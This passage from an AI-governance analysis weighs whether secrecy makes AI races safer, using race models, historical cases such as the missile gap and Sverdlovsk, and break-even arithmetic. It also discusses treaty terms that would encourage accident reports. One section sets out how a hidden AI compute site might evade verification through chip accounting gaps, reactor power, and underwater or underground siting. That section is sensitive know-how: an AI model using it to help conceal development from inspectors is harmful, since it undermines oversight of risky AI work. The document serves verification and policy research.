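If everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by accepting a safety level of *s* − Δ or lower. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety only to Δ/*e* before the second team gains by overtaking. When Δ is close to zero, both teams will take almost no precautions, even if they are highly capable.

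The researchers' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but secrecy cannot produce it, because the people in a hidden program still know what their own models can do. Hiding only moves a race from the last column of the table to the one before it, which makes the race safer in three of the four rows but more dangerous in the third, where the teams are less hostile and gain more by cutting corners.

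The model also assumes that precautions work equally well in secret. In the top row, secrecy lowers the chance of disaster from 42 to 33 per cent, so the benefit disappears if losing outside review makes a disaster over a quarter more likely. In the earlier illustration of successive checks, losing the outsiders increased the number of missed faults by about a third, even when they had added little. In the second row, the benefit is larger and would disappear only if secrecy made a disaster at least 2.75 times as likely.

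Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so the team with the higher score no longer always wins. A number they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises a team's chance of winning. They found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In their main example, with two bitter rivals, private information becomes safer once decisiveness reaches about 6. At that level, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 per cent of the time.

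They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Physicists had worked on the atomic bomb out of a similar fear of Germany. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

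Publicity has also started races. When the Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans learned that they were close behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race, though its neighbours could hardly have built bombs in response. These brief examples were chosen to fit the model, so they do not test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also get some history wrong, dating the Sverdlovsk outbreak to 1982.

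They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and developers can predict their progress. That describes much of today's AI development, so private information might make an AI race somewhat safer. But both models assume that the rivals will race, so they don't cover whether the rivals could agree to slow down.

### Hidden progress and agreements to slow down

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that can each stop for good. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until there is a disaster, even though each would rather stop if the other did.

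Amodei publicly called for slower development in September, and the heads of several other American AI companies supported him. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), from the same month, presents a second model, in which two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes safety research. The firms can agree to advance no faster than *g*, and each can threaten to race if the other cheats.

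Hidden progress weakens this threat. If a new model stays secret for a time *L*, a cheating firm can race until its rival notices and gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed. For example, if safety research moves at half the maximum speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheating firm gains three months of full-speed progress. At moderate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a slow pace only if *L* is short enough. If the risk is low, they race anyway, and if it is high enough, each has reason to slow down whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

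More transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, when the firms only partly trust each other, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, though still faster news removes the temptation. Both models have only two players, and the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, but governments would face the same basic problem. A state that suspects hidden programs abroad has less reason to keep its own promise to slow down.

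### Which secrets are worth keeping

Secrecy about methods can also lower the risk, by giving a leading developer time to be careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He worried that if everyone has the same algorithms, many developers will be close to the front. Suppose a finished system still needs six more months of safety work. A leader with a year's advantage can do that work and stay ahead, but one with only a month's advantage would lose its place, perhaps to a developer that skips the work.

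But Bostrom thought that outsiders might help more with safety than with capability, because developers soon find out if a system cannot do a task but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. He therefore supported sharing safety methods and letting outsiders examine a project's plans and goals. He was less sure about publishing capabilities, because doing so would help society prepare but might intensify the race.

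Secrecy is most clearly useful for protecting a model's weights. Anyone who obtains them can remove the model's safeguards or misuse it where its developer cannot see, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Knowledge is harder to keep secret. Physicists published important results on nuclear fission until about 1940, when American scientists began to conceal theirs. Soviet spies still obtained enough information to speed up their country's bomb by perhaps a year or two, according to an estimate that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

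Daniel Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he expected it to cause an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. In the AI Futures Project essay, he explains why he changed his mind. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a company announces its progress, and that spies will keep the Chinese government informed. Secrecy would then mainly keep information from the public. He had also hoped that if well-meaning people built AGI first, they would prevent others from seizing power with it, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse that power.

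Kokotajlo's point about spies is stronger for governments than for companies, which may know much less about their competitors. An announcement could show a smaller competitor which research to copy and help it raise money. The support for slowing down in 2026 also suggests that not every developer is determined to race regardless. But if some would slow down together, they need to see each other's progress, which is a better argument against secrecy than Kokotajlo's.

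An AI race can cause secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such secrecy would make it harder to debate the risks in public and harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Hiding a program to calm a race therefore does some harm even if it works, because it withholds information that might have persuaded people to stop.

None of the good reasons for guarding weights requires a hidden program. A company can keep its weights secure and still tell a regulator what its model can do. A classified state project can also secure its weights and share this information with reviewers who have security clearances.

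### How large a hidden program could be

An agreement's supporters could also argue that any AI work it drives into hiding will be smaller and weaker. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 20.2 million AI chips have been produced and that public information links 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips, or about 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden computing centre.

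A hidden site with a million chips is unlikely. Verification researchers more often consider a site as powerful as 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* judges even this difficult, though not impossible, to conceal. It would need about 130 megawatts of electricity, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A demand that large could show up on the power grid, but a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply it instead. The work chips do per watt also increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same computing would need only about 32 megawatts after three years.

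The site could be underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site of this size is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, and that inspectors could listen for it with small underwater microphones. Builders could disguise an underground site as a mine. It would be easier to repair than an underwater site, and its construction would be easier to hide, but the finished site might be easier to detect.

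Smaller programs have fewer resources, but they are not necessarily more careful. In the race models, a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. A government that breaks an agreement to catch up with a rival may reason the same way, and it has few chips to spare for monitoring its models. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

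*Racing to the Precipice* also counts only disasters caused by the winner, but a hidden program can have an accident without winning. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause disasters too, the danger rose because each side's precautions then partly benefited its rival, so both sides took fewer.

### A break-even calculation

These effects might cancel out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without an agreement there are ten open programs, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, or 0.2 accidents a year on average. Now suppose an agreement stops eight of them and drives the other two into hiding. If hiding makes a serious accident five times as likely in each, their yearly chance rises to 10 per cent, and the average is still 0.2 accidents a year.

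The break-even multiplier is the number of open programs replaced divided by the number hidden, in this case 10/2 = 5. If hiding makes a program less than five times as dangerous, the agreement reduces accidents. Programs that stay open at the same risk do not affect the multiplier, and neither do programs that would have been secret anyway.

The multiplier changes if accidents in hidden programs do more or less harm than accidents in open ones:

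| Harm from a hidden accident, compared with an open one | Break-even with two hidden programs | Break-even with four hidden programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half as much | 10 | 5 |
| The same | 5 | 2.5 |
| Three times as much | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The top row might apply if hidden programs have much weaker models, and the bottom row if their leaders keep accidents secret until nobody can contain them. A figure below 1 means the agreement does more harm than good unless the hidden programs are safer than the open ones they replace.

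Nobody has measured how much secrecy multiplies accidents in AI programs. In the illustration of successive checks, it multiplied the number of missed faults by about 1.3 to 7. If the harm from each accident stays the same, an agreement that stops eight programs out of ten would lower the total risk across most of that range.

But secrecy might also make each accident worse. At Sverdlovsk, a prompt warning might have saved 45 to 60 of the 66 people known to have died. If so, silence multiplied the deaths by somewhere between 3 and 11. The estimate of lives saved was optimistic, so the low end is more believable, but even a factor of three lowers the break-even multiplier to 1.7, and hidden programs could easily be more dangerous than that.

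The delay would matter less if an AI accident happened too fast for anyone to contain, or if it disabled everyone's defences at once. Secrecy could then hardly make the accident worse, and the number of programs and the strength of their models would matter more. This favours an agreement, provided the hidden programs are weaker.

An agreement would probably also reduce risk more over time, because open programs would otherwise keep building more capable models. If each open program's yearly risk of an accident doubled from 2 to 4 to 8 per cent, the ten programs would average 1.4 accidents in total over three years. If the two hidden programs were short of chips and made no progress, each would have to be almost 12 times as dangerous as an open program in its first year to match that total. In practice they would make some progress, which would lower this figure.

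An agreement that stops most programs would probably reduce the number of accidents even if it drives a few into hiding. The benefit is much less certain if many programs hide, or if violators stay silent while an accident spreads. Negotiators can address both problems when they draft the agreement.

### Terms that would encourage accident reports

One way to reduce hiding is to reward states for staying within the agreement. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which a state that is behind gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range. An agreement could also allow some advanced work under inspection, so that developers have a lawful alternative to hiding.

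Some states would still cheat, so the agreement would have to make it easier for them to admit an accident. At Sverdlovsk, the treaty gave Soviet leaders another reason to hide the truth. A promise not to raise the penalty when a violator confesses would remove one reason for silence, but it would seldom be enough. Suppose the penalty is 100 units and inspectors catch 40 per cent of violators. A violator that confesses faces a penalty of 100 for certain, while one that stays silent faces 40 on average. It will confess only if the penalty for confessing is well below 40, or if the accident is likely to expose it anyway.

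Lowering the penalty for violators who confess makes cheating more attractive, and how much more depends on who can get the discount. Suppose violators face an average penalty of 40, and those who confess face 30. If the discount applies only after a serious accident, and one violator in ten has one, the average falls only to 39. If anyone can confess at any time, a state can plan to cheat for as long as it likes and then confess, and the average falls to 30 or less. A discount for prompt accident reports therefore weakens deterrence much less than a general one. Inspectors would have to check the reports, because a violator might invent an accident to qualify, and the violator should still have to end the forbidden work.

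A state may be unwilling to end its hidden work in return for a lighter penalty. The Soviet army wanted to keep making biological weapons, and no reduction in the penalty would have made up for losing them. A full amnesty would probably appeal most to leaders who already feared exposure or had become frightened of their own models. Amnesty might be worth offering to a state that warns the world within hours of losing control of a model, when a warning can save the most lives. Granting it for a report made months later would give up a penalty for much less benefit.

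Confidential safety advice would reach programs that have not had an accident yet. An adviser separate from the inspectors could answer anonymous questions about containment or testing and pass on warnings without naming their source. But the advice would also help violators. Advice that makes a model more reliable may make it more useful, and a government frightened by a failure might have stopped if nobody had helped it. Other states might refuse to fund an adviser who knew about violations and kept quiet. Publishing safety methods for everyone, as Bostrom recommended, avoids that problem, though it cannot help with a fault that only one program has.

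Protected disclosure would let an employee of a hidden program report an accident without the report becoming evidence against the program. This would ease the fear that every safety complaint leads to exposure. It could also weaken enforcement more than any of the other terms, because inspectors may depend on insiders to find what satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that inspections would struggle against well-hidden sites with strong security.

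A narrower rule would always protect the employee from punishment, but would protect the program only when the report concerned an immediate danger to outsiders. Inspectors could use every other report against the program. Employees might find that distinction hard to trust, especially if their own government was the violator, so the people receiving the reports would need to be outside that government's control.
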